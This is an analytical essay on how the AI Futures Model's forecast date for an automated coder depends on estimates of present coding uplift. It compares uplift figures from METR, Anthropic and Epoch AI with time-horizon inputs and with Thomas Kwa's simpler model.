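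As in the FTM, an automation curve relates effective compute to the share of tasks automated, but here the tasks are all coding tasks. The curve is logistic, so it starts almost flat, steepens, and flattens again. By default it levels off at 105 percent, because a curve that levelled off at exactly 100 percent would never reach it.

Nobody can directly observe AI's share of coding tasks, so the developers start from coding uplift. An uplift of 2 means that AI helps as much as doubling the number of software engineers would. The first version of the model used a median uplift of 1.8. Because large teams are hard to coordinate, the model takes the square root of the uplift to calculate how much faster coding goes. An uplift of 1.8 makes coding about 1.3 times as fast.

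The equations described under *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the forum version of the announcement, let us convert uplift into a share. Suppose AI labour is practically unlimited on the tasks AI can do, and engineers move to the remaining tasks. If f is AI's share of coding tasks, the default settings give

uplift = (1 ÷ (1 − f))^1.5

An uplift of 1.8 then means that AI does 32 percent of coding tasks, or more if AI labour is limited.

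Three conditions together determine the curve: present uplift, how widely coding tasks differ in difficulty, and how much effective compute an AC needs.

### The first version and its sensitivity tests

In the first version, the AI Futures Project estimated the compute needed for an AC from METR's measurements of AI's time horizon. The time horizon is the length of coding task, measured by how long it takes a person, that AI completes at a given success rate. The project used a rate of 80 percent and extrapolated the time horizon as effective compute grows, until the horizon reached the length a forecaster thought an AC would need.

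Raising the present uplift from 1.8 to 3 would therefore not change the effective compute needed for the AC. The date could still change, but only because AI would help more with research along the way. The same happens in the FTM when a forecaster raises the starting share and keeps the full-automation requirement fixed.

The next table shows how other inputs moved the date. The first two rows come from Eli Lifland, one of the developers, who compared his settings with Kokotajlo's for the AI Futures Project. The second row includes the first row's change as well as its own. The last row uses Kokotajlo's settings from December 2025.

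| Change | Arrival of the AC |
|---|---|
| Time horizon doubles every 4.5 months instead of every 4 | October 2028 instead of June 2028 |
| An AC needs a time horizon of 125 years instead of 1 year | December 2029 instead of October 2028 |
| Each doubling of the time horizon is as hard as the last, instead of easier | 2034 instead of 2029 |

The assumption in the last row can have an even larger effect. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa warns that it could move the projected AC date from 2028 to 2049. He thinks time horizon is too poorly defined for anyone to settle the matter.

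All three changes alter the compute an AC needs, so they test the effect of the distance to the milestone. The posts announcing the model and its updates don't report a run that varies only the present uplift. Kwa's notes on the sensitivity analysis list the same three inputs as having a large effect on the AC's date and don't include present uplift. It probably ranks below all three, but its exact effect is unknown.

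The new model put a similar coding milestone about five years later than the group's previous model did, and roughly two of those years came from a smaller effect of automation before the milestone. The old model had assumed that if AI doubled the speed of software research, algorithms would improve twice as fast forever, although each improvement is harder to find than the last. It also assumed larger uplifts midway to the milestone. The two years therefore reflect changes to how uplift grows before the milestone and to the returns on research, and are not an estimate of the effect of a different starting uplift.

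The first large revision of the dates also had little to do with present uplift. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the AC from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Time horizons had kept growing fast with new models, and both forecasters shortened their estimates of the doubling time. Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon an AC needs from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The update also revised the estimate of present uplift, but listed this among the minor changes.

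### Estimates of present uplift

In August, the AI Futures Project began using uplift and AI companies' revenue to estimate how much compute an AC needs, with the most weight on uplift. Kokotajlo's median estimate of present uplift is 2, but the evidence behind it varies widely.

At the low end, METR's study of open-source developers found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2. The developers are paid $50 an hour, choose their own tasks, and do half of them without AI. METR (2026) says the result is probably too low because the study loses the people and tasks that AI probably helps most. More developers now refuse to do half their work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI.

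At the high end, Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4 in an April survey. Ryan Greenblatt privately estimated 1.7 for AI research labour as a whole, and the figure for coding alone is presumably higher.

Records of finished code give another view. METR (2026) started from an eightfold increase in the code that Anthropic merges each day. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and the rest of their work has not sped up, METR's formula gives

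8^0.5 = 2.8

This is the speed-up for all of a researcher's work, so it isn't directly comparable with the model's coding uplift. It depends on the fraction of time spent coding, which METR took from informal conversations. Using a third instead of a half would give a speed-up of 2.0. If much of the extra code has little value, the true speed-up is smaller still.

Epoch AI studied 41 core contributors to OpenAI's public Codex repository and used language models to estimate how long each contribution would have taken without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, contributors produced work estimated to take more than 24 hours without AI on 8 percent of their working days, up from 2 percent a year earlier. Epoch AI treats these estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently.

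### How far a different uplift moves the date

The August update includes a simplified model with only three inputs, which gives results similar to the full one. It assumes that the gain from AI (uplift minus 1) doubles at regular intervals:

months to the AC = doubling time × log₂((uplift at the AC − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates are a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 at the AC. The gain, which is the uplift minus 1, must therefore grow from 1 to 19, and this takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table varies the present uplift while keeping his other two inputs, and counts from August 2026. The share of coding tasks is a minimum calculated with the earlier formula.

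| Present uplift | Basis | Share of coding tasks | Months to the AC | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of METR's study | 3% | 44 | Spring 2030 |
| 1.2 | High end of METR's study | 11% | 33 | Spring 2029 |
| 1.7 | Greenblatt's estimate | 30% | 24 | Summer 2028 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | 37% | 21 | Spring 2028 |
| 4 | Anthropic's survey | 60% | 13 | Autumn 2027 |

Even without the lowest figure, which is hard to believe given METR's account of the study, the dates span about 20 months. The other inputs move the date less over the values the update discusses. Raising the uplift at the AC from 20 to 32, the median in the full model, delays the date by less than four months. Shortening the doubling time from 5 months to 3.5 brings it forward by about six months.

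In this formula, halving the present gain delays the AC as much as doubling the gain an AC requires. The present gain affects the arrival date more only because estimates of it differ more. It is 0.2 in one source and 3 in another, a factor of 15, while the two values for the required gain differ by a factor of 1.6.

But the requirement may be less certain than those two values suggest. One reader of the update asked why a speed-up of any size would let a company do without programmers. Under the model's equations, uplift could reach 20 while people still did as much as 14 percent of coding tasks, and a company that needed those tasks done couldn't dismiss the people doing them. If the requirement were an uplift of 100, the AC would arrive a year later than in Kokotajlo's median case.

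The effect of present uplift also depends on whether the doubling time stays fixed. Anthropic's surveys showed uplift rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the gain (uplift minus 1) doubled 3.6 times, or about once every two months. The AI Futures Project lengthened this doubling time to 3.5 months because the model behind the second result, Claude Mythos Preview, was well ahead of the long-term trend. If the first survey was right but the second should have found an uplift of 2, the gain doubled only twice, and the same adjustment gives a doubling time of about 6 months. The AC would then be 27 months away, compared with 9 if both surveys were right. With a fixed doubling time of 5 months, lowering present uplift from 4 to 2 adds only 8 months.

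Kokotajlo is more doubtful of the level of uplift that Anthropic's staff report than of its growth. If they always exaggerate the gain threefold, the true gains were 0.08 and 1, but the doubling time is still correct. That supports changing only the present uplift, unless the exaggeration has grown along with enthusiasm for the tools.

Switching to uplift barely changed the group's published dates. Kokotajlo found that uplift, revenue and time horizon all gave nearly the same date for the AC, and then moved his forecast one month earlier because of how closely events had followed the group's *AI 2027* scenario. The update reports no shift caused by a revised estimate of present uplift. The agreement between the methods is encouraging, but the same person chose the inputs for all three, and the group acknowledges that its existing views may have influenced its choices.

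### A simpler model that varies the starting share

Kwa's model has 8 inputs, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and it does vary the share of AI research and development that AI can do at present. In his simulations, that share is between 25 and 50 percent in January 2026. The projected share levels off at 100 percent, so he tracks the date when it reaches 99 percent. The median date is in 2032.

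The curve's steepness corresponds to the compute gap. Kwa assumes that raising the automated share from 50 to 73 percent takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. At the midpoint of that range on a logarithmic scale, raising the present share from 25 to 50 percent reduces the distance to 99 percent from 7.05 to 5.69 orders of magnitude of effective compute. With the present share at 37.5 percent, varying the steepness changes that distance from 3.3 to 9.3 orders of magnitude. At the growth rate Kwa assumes for early 2026, about thirteenfold a year, the uncertainty about the share shifts the projected date by 15 months, and the uncertainty about the steepness shifts it by more than five years.

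The simulations, which include AI's help with research, give the same ranking. Kwa found that the date depends most on the steepness and on how quickly software improvements become harder to find. The other inputs, including the present share, had modest effects.

The starting share would matter somewhat more if the logistic curve applied to the whole economy. On a logistic curve with 4 OOMs between 20 and 99 percent, going from 1 to 10 percent takes 1.6 OOMs, compared with 1.0 on the FTM's curve. Going from 1 to 20 percent takes 2.1 OOMs, close to the FTM's 1.9, so the curves differ mainly in how much of that distance falls below 10 percent.

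### What the dates refer to

None of the AI Futures Model's milestones corresponds to the 20 percent threshold. AI could replace a company's programmers while doing either more or less than 20 percent of the economy's cognitive work.

The model's closest milestone to full automation is AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. An AI meets this standard in the model if it could automate 95 percent of remote jobs in the United States after three months of preparation. The AI Futures Project calls its conversion from research ability to general ability very rough, and the model leaves out automation of hardware research and the wider economy.

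Present coding uplift is also of little help in predicting progress after the AC, which depends mainly on research taste, the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. Lifland assumes that AI's research taste will improve more slowly than Kokotajlo does. When he substituted his rate for Kokotajlo's, the projected time from the AC to superintelligence rose from 1 year to 1.75 years.
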